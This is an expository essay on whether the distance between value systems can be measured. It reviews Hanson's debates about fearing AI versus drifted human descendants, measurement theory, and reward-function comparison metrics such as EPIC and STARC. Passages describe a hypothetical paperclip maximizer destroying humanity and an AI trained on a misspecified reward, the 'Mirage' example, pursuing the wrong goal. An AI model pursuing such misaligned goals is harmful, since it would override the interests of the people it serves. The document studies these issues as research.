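# Can the Distance Between Two Value Systems Be Measured?

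## The dispute over distant values, and the example used to test it

A value system is whatever in an agent, whether a person, an animal or a machine, determines which outcomes it counts as better or worse for their own sake. This excludes anything the agent wants only as a means. For example, a miser and a spendthrift both want money, but only the miser wants it for its own sake, so only the miser's value system includes it.

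People often describe value systems as close to or distant from one another. A modern reader may find the values in a Jane Austen novel close to her own and those in the *Iliad* much more distant. Writers on the long-term future make the same comparison with beings who do not exist yet. It matters more to them because it bears on which beings we could be content to leave the world to. They seldom say what this distance consists of, or how anyone could tell which of two distances is greater.

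The dispute often involves two imagined cases. A paperclip maximizer is a very capable agent whose only final goal is more paperclips. It would take apart people and planets for their metal, without malice, because it has no other use for them. Strange posthumans are descendants of humans, by birth, modification or uploading (copying a mind into a computer), whose values have changed so much that we would find them alien. Many people feel sure that the paperclip maximizer's values are further from ours than the posthumans' are, and the economist Robin Hanson has spent years asking them why.

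### Hanson's challenge

Hanson's *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) starts from three assumptions: humans are culturally very plastic; their cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at a pace that roughly followed technology and the economy; and that pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If all three hold, our descendants will soon have values very unlike ours even if nobody builds a powerful AI.

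Hanson compared this default future with the scenario that most worried his readers, in which a single AI suddenly improves itself, conquers everything and kills everyone. He found the two surprisingly similar, although the AI would come from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting, would change faster, and, being alone, would have less reason than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. He doubted that being made of metal mattered. Most people who answered him still feared AIs far more than future humans because they presumed that "such humans must still share far more of what we value", but he complained that they could not say much about why.

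That spring Hanson invited critics to debate him on video, and his *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* lists fourteen of the resulting conversations. He did this partly because of a forecasting study by Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock. The median AI expert in the study gave a 3.9% chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 humans alive by 2100, while the median "superforecaster" (someone with a strong record of prediction) gave 0.38%. Hanson had heard a rumour that the study covered four large risks and that long discussion narrowed the gap between the groups on all of them except AI.

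No full transcript of the talks is in common use. The most convenient record is *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a long paraphrase by Frank Lantz. He designed a computer game in which the player is a paperclip maximizer and the main enemies are its offspring, whose values have drifted. Lantz warns that he compressed and reworded what people said, so his text is good evidence of their positions but not of their exact words.

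By Hanson's account, the AI researcher Katja Grace began from the thought that it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produce nothing she thinks good. Hanson answered that human values had already changed on gender, family, work and religion. Grace replied that instrumental values change a lot, but that the core values beneath them, for example the enjoyment of happiness, have changed much less. She argued that biology keeps humans near that core, whereas an AI could have any values at all. She also thought it would matter whether the future contained anyone having experiences.

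Hanson asked anyone who appeals to a core how abstractly it should be described. If you love a particular song, you might not mind losing it as long as people still like hip hop. You might accept losing hip hop if music survives, and losing music if people still enjoy something complex and skilful that resembles it. Hanson knew of no principle that determines where to stop. Grace answered that you have reason to preserve whatever you do value. That is true, but it doesn't settle how abstractly to describe what you value, and the distance between two value systems depends on that description. If we list favourite songs, our grandchildren's values are already far from ours, but if we list "something like music", those of a civilization a million years from now may be close.

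Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, instead thought that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would be shocked by the modern world for a while but would then approve of much of it, including most of its values. Hanson countered with a list of things such a visitor would hate, from the neglect of the gods and family lineage to the habit of talking back to authority. Mowshowitz also considered the reverse case. A galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC would not delight him, but he could mostly live with it, which he attributed to specific features of physical, biological humans. He openly accepted being partial to them, and said he would also be upset if his own grandchildren differed from him in the way he expects AIs to differ.

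Readers of Grace's post *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, which links to the recording, made similar arguments. One listed a child's laughter, music, dance and a good meal as things we share with other humans but not with a "SquiggleBot", an AI that fills space with meaningless squiggles.

### Descendants of another sort

Later in 2023, Hanson took the argument further in a Quillette essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*. He defined a person's "genes" broadly, as whatever parts of them code for their own behaviour and that of their descendants. He argued that for at least ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA. Engineers are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value things such as laughter, friendship, music and law, and those AIs will tend to pass these tendencies on to the AIs they help build. Hanson concluded that AIs therefore pass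 on our genes and are "literally our descendants". Because natural selection favours creatures that side with their descendants, even strange ones, he considered an instinct to fight AIs an evolutionary mistake.

He compared AIs to people who might one day settle space. Someone might want to forbid all emigration from Earth because space is bigger and its inhabitants would one day dominate us. But no space people exist yet, and future ones would be our own children. On his view, AIs are also our children, moving out into the space of possible minds.

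Hanson's argument combines the claim that AIs will resemble us, because we are shaping them to, with the claim that we should favour them whether or not they do, because they descend from us. Only the claim about resemblance concerns distance, and it is the weaker of the two as he argues it. Descent by itself doesn't limit how far a lineage can drift from its ancestors, which was the point of his argument about humans. When he told Mowshowitz that AIs could inherit our cultural choices, Mowshowitz replied, in Lantz's paraphrase, that nobody knows how to make them do so. Nor does a creature have reason to want something just because natural selection favours it.

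### What the two sides share

Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, tidied Hanson's critique into an argument that one can check line by line. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who takes the danger from AI seriously, and his version runs as follows:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are likelier to murder, overthrow governments and seize property, and likelier to have values whose pursuit would leave the future with almost no value.
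2. AIs are in fact no likelier than future humans to do or be any of this.
3. So the extra fear is arbitrary partiality towards one's own group. Hanson's verb for this is to "other" the AIs.

The argument depends on line 2, and Carlsmith splits the support for it into two claims, that AIs will be more like us than the worriers expect and that future humans will be less like us. He finds the first under-argued, because he thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the fact that companies will train AIs to fit into a human economy to the conclusion that their values will be relevantly similar to human ones. The second interests him more. Suppose human values would drift, without AI, until our descendants were "as paperclippers relative to us". Hanson wants us to relax about AI, but if AIs and future humans are equally distant from us, we can't conclude from that alone whether to fear both or neither.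 Carlsmith points out that a person who cares whether the future has value would draw the opposite lesson and try to steer the values of future humans too. He dislikes that conclusion, and in his next essay he credits Hanson with having found "a real discomfort", but the logic seems right.

Hanson attributes the disagreement to partiality toward humans. He observes that the people who feel most partial also expect human values to change slowly and within some fixed core, expect AIs to be deceptive and uniform, and give less moral weight to AI experience. He takes this clustering as evidence that partiality drives all of these opinions. The evidence is thin, because a person who believed, for whatever reason, that AI values will lie much further from ours than human values ever will would tend to hold several of these opinions too.

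Both parties talk as though values could be nearer or further apart. Grace and Mowshowitz need this in order to say that humans stay close to a core and AIs may not. Hanson needs it even more, because he equates two distances. He expects our AI descendants to differ from an alien civilization's AIs about as much as we now differ from the biological ancestors of those alien AIs. He also told Mowshowitz, again by Lantz's account, that a future of vast uniformity would disappoint him, so he does have a limit. Carlsmith asks in a footnote, "How alien is too alien?" and adds that Hanson tends not to say. Hanson was still arguing his case in 2025 in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a response to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on why superhuman AI would kill everyone.

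The computer scientist Scott Aaronson came closest to asking for a definition. Hanson had described a common fear that a long random walk through the space of possible values would end somewhere worthless. Aaronson replied, in Lantz's paraphrase, that he did not know what the measure over possible values was supposed to be. Hanson distinguished the values AIs have when people first build them from those they evolve later, but he did not give a measure before the talk moved on.

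### Differences in degree and in kind

Grace and Mowshowitz think the paperclip maximizer differs from us in more than amount. People usually express this by saying that posthumans would differ from us in degree and the maximizer in kind, but "in kind" is hard to define.

The American philosopher Mortimer Adler distinguished differences in degree from differences in kind while asking how humans differ from other animals. His *Intellect* (2020) reissues a chapter he wrote some twenty years after a 1967 book on the same question. Adler says two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, as when one airport runway is longer than another. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as a triangle has angles and a circle has none.

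A difference in kind can mean a **missing feature**, a property that one thing has and the other lacks. A bicycle lacks the engine a car has, and making the bicycle longer won't give it one. Adler adds that one missing property is enough, and that further ones make us more certain of the difference in kind but don't make it any greater. So a difference of this sort has no size, and calling an AI's values "very different in kind" adds nothing to calling them "different in kind".

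Missing features are too easy to find to establish a difference in kind on their own. In *Identity and "The Difference"*, a response to Adler's book, Judith Economos (1968) observes that by his definition a man with two whole arms differs in kind from a man with one. She also shows that, unless someone restricts which properties count, every individual differs radically in kind from every other, simply by being that individual. The same problem arises with values. The paperclip maximizer has no concern for joy, but most humans have no concern for stamps, and few would call a stamp collector's values different in kind from their own. Calling the maximizer's values different in kind therefore requires an argument that joy is the sort of feature whose absence matters.

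People also say "different in kind" when they mean a **gap**. A shop might stock espresso cups and buckets but nothing in between. Capacity is a matter of degree, yet no customer would confuse the two. Adler called such differences in kind merely apparent, because intermediates are possible even though none are present. He thought biological species were like this. In *Mortimer Adler lectures; The continuity of nature, part 2*, he argues that if all organisms could breed freely with one another, intermediate forms would fill the gaps and only differences in degree would remain. A gap depends on what happens to exist, so the shop could close its gap by stocking mugs.

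The remaining sense is a **threshold**, where gradual change has an abrupt effect. Water warmed from 20 to 60 degrees Celsius stays liquid, but ice warmed from one degree below freezing to one degree above melts, and you can no longer walk on it. In Economos's general form of the pattern, one thing has at least a threshold amount N of some property P, another has less than N, and this explains why the first has some further property Q and the second lacks it.

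Adler called a difference in kind *superficial* if it rests in this way on an underlying difference in degree, and *radical* if no such threshold explains it. He wrote that a radical difference between humans and other animals would be "the one and only breach in the continuity of nature". He declined to give an example from the rest of nature because he was fairly confident that someone would find a difference in degree beneath it.

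"Superficial" is a misleading word because it suggests that the difference does not matter. If Hanson is right that a series of small steps leads from our values to those of any AI, it follows at most that the difference is not radical. A threshold between worthwhile and worthless futures could still lie somewhere along the way.

### Three agents and four futures

We can try out proposed measures on a small numerical example. It assigns invented utility functions to a present-day human H, a strange posthuman P and a paperclip maximizer C. A utility function is a table or formula that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Here, an empty universe gets zero.

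| Future | Human H | Posthuman P | Paperclip maximizer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A flourishing human-like civilization | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| (b) An alien but joyful posthuman civilization | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| (c) A universe of paperclips | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| (d) A universe of suffering | −10 | −8 | 0 |

H and P rank different civilizations first, but each scores the other's top choice well above an empty universe, and both rank the universe of suffering last. Both give a universe of paperclips the same score as an empty one. C gives the human-like future a 1 only because it contains a few paperclips. C gives no weight to joy or suffering, so it scores (b) and (d) equally, whereas H scores them 16 points apart and P scores them 18 apart.

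The numbers record each agent's verdicts but not the reasons for them. H could give the posthuman future the same 6 for its joy, for its beauty, or because its inhabitants descend from humans. The table is also not neutral in the dispute, since it makes P much friendlier to H's hopes than C is. Hanson, by Lantz's account, regards a paperclip maximizer as a cartoonish extreme, and would expect real AIs to look more like P. Carlsmith imagines our own descendants drifting until their world is worthless to us, which would change one entry in H's column from a 6 to a 0.

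## What a distance needs in order to mean something

We can compute a distance from the table of four futures by adding up the absolute differences between two agents' numbers for each future. The human and the strange posthuman are 12 apart, and the human and the paperclip maximizer are 35 apart. Most people would expect that order, but it results from the units the table happens to use. To see why, we need a few ideas from mathematics and measurement theory.

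### Metrics and pseudometrics

A metric is a rule that gives every pair of items a number and meets four conditions. The number is never negative, is zero only when the two items are identical, and is the same in both directions. The numbers must also obey the triangle inequality, which means the direct distance between two items is never greater than the distance by way of a third. Straight-line distance between towns is a metric, but driving time is not, because one-way streets can make the trip out quicker than the trip back.

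Hanson pictures descendants whose values drift a little in every generation. By the triangle inequality, if no generation moves more than one unit from its parents, the hundredth is at most a hundred units from the founders. That limit is high, so small steps alone do not keep a lineage close to its founders.

The four conditions are also very weak. The psychologist Amos Tversky pointed out in *Features of Similarity* (1977) that you can satisfy them by giving every item distance 0 from itself and distance 1 from everything else. The paperclip maximizer, the posthumans and your next-door neighbour would then all have values equally far from yours.

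To compare values we need a pseudometric, which is like a metric except that it may give distance zero to items that differ. If we compare people only by height, two strangers who are both 170 centimetres tall are at distance zero. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses pseudometrics to compare reward functions. These are the machine-learning counterpart of utility functions, and they score single steps of behaviour. Two reward functions can contain different numbers and still rank every way of behaving identically, in which case the distance between them should be zero. The same applies to utility functions, since doubling every entry in H's column of the table doesn't change what H wants.

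### Twice as hot

Measurement theory explains which differences in the numbers are differences in the values, usually with the example of temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* compares two objects at 60 and 30 degrees Celsius. The hotter object is not twice as hot, even though 60 is twice 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6.

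The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by their admissible transformations, the changes one can make to the numbers without losing information. An ordinal scale records only order. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but any other rising series of numbers would work. An interval scale also records how differences compare. One can multiply all its numbers by a positive constant and add another constant, which is how Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length or mass, has a natural zero, so one can only multiply its numbers by a positive constant.

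They determine which numerical statements are meaningful. In Fred Roberts's formulation, quoted in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, a statement is meaningful if no admissible transformation changes whether it is true. A meaningful statement can still be false. Roberts's example, in *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement*, is the claim that he weighs more than the elephant in the zoo, which is meaningful because it is false in every unit. "Twice as hot" is meaningless because it can be true in Celsius and false in Fahrenheit for the same two temperatures.

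People still argue about how much the rule forbids. *Measured Inference* describes an intermediate position, due to Marcus-Roberts and Roberts, that allows any calculation but holds that only meaningful hypotheses are of scientific interest. Even this mild version of the rule creates problems for distances between values.

Utilities usually have an interval scale, because their numbers represent choices between gambles. H gives the alien but joyful civilization a 6. This means H would be equally content with that civilization for certain or with a 60% chance of the human-like civilization and a 40% chance of an empty universe. Multiplying all of H's numbers by 100, or adding 7 to each, would not change H's choices.

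Plain subtraction doesn't account for this. Multiplying H's column by 100 gives a column 2,574 units from the original, although both describe the same person. Suppose instead that H's column is divided by 100 and compared with a copy that has every sign reversed, which describes an agent who likes the universe of suffering best. These two columns are only 0.52 units apart, although they rank the four futures in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues make the same two criticisms of the ordinary straight-line distance between reward functions.

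The comparison between the posthuman and the maximizer has the same problem. Multiplying the posthuman's column by 10 doesn't change what the posthuman wants, but it raises its distance from the human from 12 to 194. The maximizer is still at 35, so it is now the closer of the two. As long as distance means plain subtraction, "the posthuman is closer to us" is true in some units and false in others, just like "twice as hot". Skalse and colleagues fix this by putting functions on a common scale before comparing them.

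Ratios of utilities have a related problem. The claim that H finds the alien civilization 60% as good as the human-like one depends on our decision to assign zero to an empty universe. Some claims need a true zero. The philosopher Patrick Suppes argued, for example, that the law relating a surface's temperature to the energy it radiates is meaningful only if the temperature scale starts at absolute zero. Whether value has an absolute zero is an ethical question that we can't answer from the table.

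Often, though, a claim can be reworded to pass the rule. Dzhafarov argues in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis* that any unambiguous statement that fails the rule will pass once the speaker states the constants that vary with the scale. For example, 60 degrees Celsius is twice as far above the freezing point of water as 30 degrees is, and this remains true in Fahrenheit. Likewise, we can make the more modest claim, true in any units, that the step from an empty universe to the alien civilization is worth 60% as much to H as the step from an empty universe to the human-like one.

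### Choosing what to compare

Even with a common scale, we still have to choose what to compare. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". He complained that a judgement of similarity means little until someone has chosen which respects to compare and how much each one matters, and that both choices change with the context. At an airport, a bystander may compare bags by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and the passengers by destination and owner, so they may well disagree about which two bags are most alike. Hanson's question about whether we value a song, hip hop or music in general raises the same difficulty for values.

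Michael Morreau observes in *It Simply Does Not Add Up* (2010) that if one candidate resembles us at least as closely as another in every respect, it also does so overall. In such cases, nobody has to weigh one respect against another. Posthumans plausibly resemble us more closely than the paperclip maximizer does in most respects, but perhaps not in all. A human can state the maximizer's goal in one sentence and understand it perfectly, whereas posthumans may want things for which we have no words. If being intelligible to us counts, someone has to weigh it against caring about joy, and Morreau has a theorem against that kind of weighing.

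Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem of 1969 shows that we can't avoid weights by simply counting shared properties. If every possible grouping of the objects in a finite collection counts as a property, any two of the objects share the same number of properties. By that count, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

The human, the posthuman and the paperclip maximizer are enough to show how it works. There are exactly eight ways to divide three agents into those that have a property and those that lack it:

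| Property | Human H | Posthuman P | Maximizer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an agent | yes | yes | yes |
| Cares about joy | yes | yes | no |
| Does not exist yet | no | yes | yes |
| Cares about joy if and only if it exists today | yes | no | yes |
| Exists today | yes | no | no |
| Cares about joy but does not exist yet | no | yes | no |
| Does not care about joy | no | no | yes |
| Is a prime number | no | no | no |

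Each pair of agents agrees on four of the eight rows. The human and the posthuman both care about joy, but the human and the maximizer share the odd "if and only if" property, and neither the posthuman nor the maximizer exists yet. Adding more properties will not break the tie, because any new property divides the three agents in a way already in the table.

Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, regarded both the theorem and Goodman's "grue" puzzle as cases of a relativity that comes from logic and language. Grue emeralds are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Almost everyone would discard the "if and only if" property and keep the one about joy, and they would be right to. But then the posthuman is closer to us because we decided that joy matters more, and that decision needs a separate defence. Economos had already found that differences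 in kind become worthless when any property may count.

The philosopher David Miller showed that a change of vocabulary can completely reverse a distance. He was arguing against the idea that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another, a closeness that Pavel Tichý had proposed to measure by counting errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on truthlikeness explains the argument using the weather. Suppose the actual weather is hot, rainy and windy. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. In this new vocabulary, the actual weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan.

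| Forecast | Errors about hot, rainy, windy | Errors about hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | 1 |

In the new vocabulary, the forecast that was nearest the truth is the furthest away. Logic gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary, even if "Minnesotan" seems like an artificial compound and "rainy" seems simple. Someone who grew up with the new words could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan".

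Defenders of distance have replied that some words mark real divisions in nature and others do not, and that a mature science would tell us which. But until we know the right words, we cannot even estimate how far a theory is from the truth. Tichý denied that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities, since what a possibility is depends partly on which others lie next to it. This removes the contradiction but creates a serious problem. If two teams of forecasters described the same weather in different vocabularies, one team could be close to the truth and the other far from it, even though neither vocabulary was better. Zwart and Franssen (2007), in *An impossibility theorem for verisimilitude*, hold that Miller's argument makes likeness relative to a framework but not meaningless.

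Choosing a framework may be easier for values than for weather, because values move agents to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one possible sign that a property is real is that it enters into causal relations. Joy passes this test, since people change jobs and move countries for it, while nobody acts for the sake of the fourth row of Watanabe's table. But a list of features based on human motives would not be neutral, because what moves a human may not move a paperclip maximizer.

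### The same distance in both directions

Tversky doubted that similarity behaves like a distance. He gave 69 Israeli students 21 pairs of countries, in which one country was more prominent than the other, and asked which order they preferred for the comparison. For every pair, most of them made the less prominent country the subject. For example, 66 of the 69 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. He then asked two groups of 77 students to rate how similar one country was to the other on a 20-point scale, with the order reversed between the groups. On average the ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first.

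To explain this, Tversky treated each object as a set of features and proposed that

similarity of a to b = θ·f(shared features) − α·f(features only a has) − β·f(features only b has),

where f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Someone who asks how similar a is to b concentrates on a, so α is larger than β. Suppose the features peculiar to North Korea have a prominence of 2 and those peculiar to China 6, with α = 1 and β = 0.5. Comparing North Korea to China then subtracts 2 + 3 = 5 from the similarity, while comparing China to North Korea subtracts 6 + 1 = 7.

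He also questioned the triangle inequality, with an example based on William James. Jamaica was similar to Cuba because the two are near each other, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. The basis for comparison changes from the first pair to the second. The same can happen with values. We might call posthumans close to us because they love joy, and call some AI close to the posthumans because neither cares about our customs, even though the AI is not close to us.

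Tversky thought similarity was symmetric in many contexts, and his model predicts symmetry when people are asked how similar two things are to each other. His experiments tested people's judgements, which can be biased. They are a good reason to distrust the intuition that posthumans are "like us", which might weaken if someone asked whether we are like them.

Some asymmetries between value systems are real, though. If the posthuman's favourite future comes about, the human loses 4 points, a fifth of the 20-point range between the human's worst and best futures. If the human's favourite comes about, the posthuman loses 6 points, a third of its 18-point range. These fractions do not depend on the units. A metric cannot show the imbalance, because it must give the same number in both directions.

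### A distance for a purpose

Goodman's own example suggests a reply to him. The pilot who asks which bags are alike has a definite question, because the plane has to balance and that depends on weight. Once you name the purpose, the answer no longer depends on who is comparing the bags. Dzhafarov similarly makes "twice as hot" meaningful by having the speaker add what the statement left out.

The distance between two value systems can depend greatly on the purpose of measuring it. Suppose two princes each want above all to be king. Someone who wants to predict their behaviour can treat their values as nearly identical, since both will flatter the same nobles and raise similar armies. Someone who wants to know how each would feel about the other ruling will find their values very far apart. Both answers are valid, but their average would be useless for either purpose.

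In the dispute between Hanson and his critics, the purpose is usually to decide which beings we could be content to leave the future to. That rules out some comparisons, such as whether an AI has the same table manners as we do, which matters little here. But it doesn't settle every choice of weights, since we might care about what such beings would do, whether they would experience anything, or whether we would approve of them after long reflection. A person can also choose a purpose afterward to get the ranking they wanted, so it is best to state the purpose before calculating anything.

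### Four tests

We can put four questions to any proposed measure of the distance between value systems. Plain subtraction does badly on all of them.

1. Does the result survive rescaling? If an admissible transformation of one agent's numbers changes which of two agents is closer to us, the ranking is meaningless. Multiplying the posthuman's column by 10 did exactly this.

2. Does the result survive a change in the list of outcomes or features? Suppose the posthuman also gives a 10 to a universe of silent crystal, to which the human and the maximizer both give 0. If we list red, green and blue crystal as three separate futures, the gap between human and posthuman grows from 12 to 42 and overtakes the maximizer's 35. The posthuman's love of crystal may be a genuine difference from us, but the number of colours on our list should not decide who is closer.

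3. Does it serve a stated purpose? Plain subtraction treats every listed future as equally important, including futures that neither agent could ever bring about. It is hard to think of a practical question about posthumans or AIs to which that would be the answer.

4. Can it tell a difference in degree from one in kind? A total of 35 looks like a larger version of 12, and nothing in it records that the maximizer gives joy no weight at all. To find a missing feature, we have to look at the separate entries before adding them up. To find a gap, we have to measure many agents and see whether any lie in between. For a threshold, we need to know what else changes as the distance grows, and where it changes abruptly.

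## Comparing what two agents want

The most direct way to compare two value systems is to compare how they judge outcomes, ignoring their reasons. The simplest method uses only each agent's ranking of the outcomes. Better methods also use the strength of each preference, and the best ones relate the result to what one agent would lose if the other chose the outcome.

### Counting reversed pairs

The Kendall distance is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. Four futures make six pairs. The human H and the strange posthuman P disagree only about which civilization is better, so they are 1 pair apart out of 6. The paperclip maximizer C reverses two of H's pairs, because it puts the universe of paperclips above both civilizations. C is also indifferent between the alien civilization and the universe of suffering, while H is not. If we count this tie as half a reversal,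 H and C are 2.5 pairs apart.

Rankings have no units, so multiplying P's numbers by 10 doesn't change its ranking. But rankings leave out how much each pair matters. Another agent could rank everything as H does, except that it puts the universe of suffering just above the universe of paperclips. That agent and P would each differ from H by one reversed pair, even though H sees a gap of 10 points between those two universes and only 4 points between the two civilizations that P reverses.

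An example in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows another limit. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but an AI has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. One pair out of three is reversed. As long as the AI can reach A, it goes there, and nobody notices the error. If A becomes unreachable, the AI goes to C, which the user likes least. The count of reversed pairs is the same in both situations, although the error is harmless in the first and serious in the second.

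### From order to strength

Gleave and colleagues wanted to check whether the reward function an AI has learned matches the one its makers intended. They compute their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), in three steps.

The first step removes differences that never affect behaviour. Suppose a robot has to cross a corridor of five numbered cells. One reward function rewards it only on arrival. A second adds a point for each cell it moves forward and subtracts a point for each cell it moves back. Every route from cell 1 to cell 5 earns the same 4 extra points, so the extra points never make one route better than another.

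This is called potential shaping. In general, every state s has a potential Φ(s), and the reward for moving from s to s′ goes up by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Over a long run, these additions add up to −Φ of the starting state, which the agent can't change.

To undo the shaping, EPIC replaces the reward R(s, a, s′), for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, with

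R(s, a, s′) + γ·(average reward for steps out of s′) − (average reward for steps out of s) − γ·(average reward for all steps).

A high potential lowers the reward for every step out of a state by the same amount. It lowers the average over those steps by that amount too, so subtracting the average cancels the potential. The last term removes any constant added to all the rewards. The futures in our table are whole outcomes with no steps between them, so only a constant needs to be removed.

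The second step correlates what remains. The Pearson correlation ρ is 1 when two sets of numbers rise together along a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises. The third step converts the correlation into a distance between 0 and 1:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Without the square root, the result would violate the triangle inequality.

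We can work this out for H and P, whose columns both average 1.5. H's four scores differ from that average by 8.5, 4.5, −1.5 and −11.5, and P's by 2.5, 8.5, −1.5 and −9.5. Multiplying the matching deviations and adding the products gives 171. The squared deviations add up to 227 for H and, coincidentally, 171 for P. The correlation is 171/√(227 × 171), or about 0.87, and the distance is 0.26. The same calculation for H and C gives a correlation of −0.05 and a distance of 0.73. Rescaling any column changes neither result, so this measure passes the test that plain subtraction failed.

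A distance of 0.73 is only slightly more than the distance between two agents with unrelated goals, whose correlation of 0 gives a distance of √0.5, or about 0.71. The maximum distance is 1, and only an agent with exactly reversed preferences, who wants the universe of suffering above all, is that far from H. By this measure, a paperclip maximizer is about as far from us as any agent whose goals are unrelated to ours, though a very capable agent can do great harm in pursuit of an unrelated goal.

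Like plain subtraction, the correlation distance doesn't distinguish a missing feature from a difference in degree. An agent that scores the first three futures as H does but gives the universe of suffering 9.7 instead of −10 has a distance of 0.71 from H, slightly less than the maximizer's. This agent loves everything H loves and also loves suffering, whereas the maximizer cares about neither joy nor suffering.

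### Which outcomes count, and how much

So far each of the four futures has counted equally. Leaving some of them out changes the distances a great deal:

| Futures compared | H to P | H to C |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| All except paperclips (c) | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| All except suffering (d) | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Only the two civilizations (a and b) | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Removing the universe of suffering from the list makes the maximizer look almost like H's exact opposite, because both rank that future below a human-like civilization. With only the two civilizations left, H and C appear to have identical values because both prefer the human-like one, though C prefers it only for its few paperclips. P now appears to be as far from H as possible, so C and P have switched places in their distance from H.

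We can get a reversal without deleting anything. If each civilization counts 30 times as much as each of the two universes, H is 0.73 from P and 0.71 from C. Someone who was nearly certain that the future would bring one of the two civilizations could defend those weights. So this measure defines a distance between two agents only once we have a list of outcomes and a weight for each.

Gleave and colleagues found the same problem in experiments with a maze, where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They wrote a reward function called Mirage that matches the true one everywhere except at an out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. When they sampled steps from an agent moving at random, Mirage was only 0.017 from the true reward function. A reward function learned by regression was farther away, at 0.036, but agents trained on it performed nearly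 as well as an expert. An agent trained on Mirage had an average true score of −30.4, against −5.2 for agents trained on the true rewards. With samples from an expert heading straight for the goal, Mirage's distance shrank to 0.00005. It rose to 0.397 only with a mixture of expert and random movement, because those samples included the spot often enough.

The researchers designed Mirage to defeat the measure, and their ordinary learned reward functions kept the same ranking under all three sampling methods. But the same concern applies to values, because two agents can agree about every familiar situation and still disagree about one that nobody thought to include in the comparison.

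Adding every conceivable outcome doesn't solve the problem either, because EPIC's averages include steps that could never happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward function will assign this step an arbitrary number, because nothing like the step occurred in training. Their alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to choose steps that are possible or nearly so. In two simulated tasks, one with a robot arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained agents better than EPIC did.

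Often most of the possible steps are missing from the data too. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) describe a grid of 100 cells, which has at least 10,000 conceivable steps from one cell to another. An agent that can only move to a neighbouring cell can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's formula divides by the number of steps a complete dataset would contain, so gaps in the data distort its averages. In a small example with eight states, the researchers applied random potential shaping and checked whether EPIC removed it. With every step sampled, the standardized reward was always the same. With a third of the steps missing, it varied with a standard deviation of 2.84, which rose to 7.36 with 77% missing. Two agents with the same goal could therefore look different only because the data was incomplete.

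Their own distance, SRRD, adds further averages that rely on steps present in the data. They tested it by using it to identify which agent had produced a reward function, assuming that functions from the same agent would be closest together. The tasks included computer games, robot control and hospital records. Across 28 combinations of task and reward type, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24, but its accuracy on the hospital records was only about 60%. Better averaging also can't show how an agent values a future that the data don't cover.

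### What the difference costs

If we want to know whom we could leave the future to, we care about how much we would lose. Regret is the amount one agent loses, by its own lights, when someone pursues another agent's goal instead. Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret from following the best plan for the wrong reward function is at most

16K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ measures the size of the numbers in the true reward function, and K is large if the best plans often take steps that were rare in the sample. Mirage doesn't contradict this theorem. An agent trained on it heads for a spot that the sample hardly covered, so K is enormous and the guarantee is nearly empty.

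The STARC distances, which Skalse and colleagues proposed, are more tightly linked to regret. Each one first removes potential shaping, along with differences in how reward is spread across an action's possible outcomes when the average is the same. Suppose an action leads to the left or the right room with equal chance. One reward function pays 10 for the left room and nothing for the right, while another pays 5 for either. The action is worth 5 on average under both, so an agent would behave the same way. Unlike EPIC, STARC treats these functions as equivalent. After removing both kinds of difference, STARC divides each function by its overall size and measures how far apart the results are.

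Once we remove the irrelevant differences, we can picture each agent's preferences as an arrow of length one. The distance between two agents depends on the angle between their arrows, which is 90 degrees for unrelated goals and 180 for reversed ones. For the four futures with equal weights, H and P are 30 degrees apart, and H and C are 93 degrees apart. In this case, the standard version of STARC in Skalse and Abate (2024), *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the same numbers as the correlation distance.

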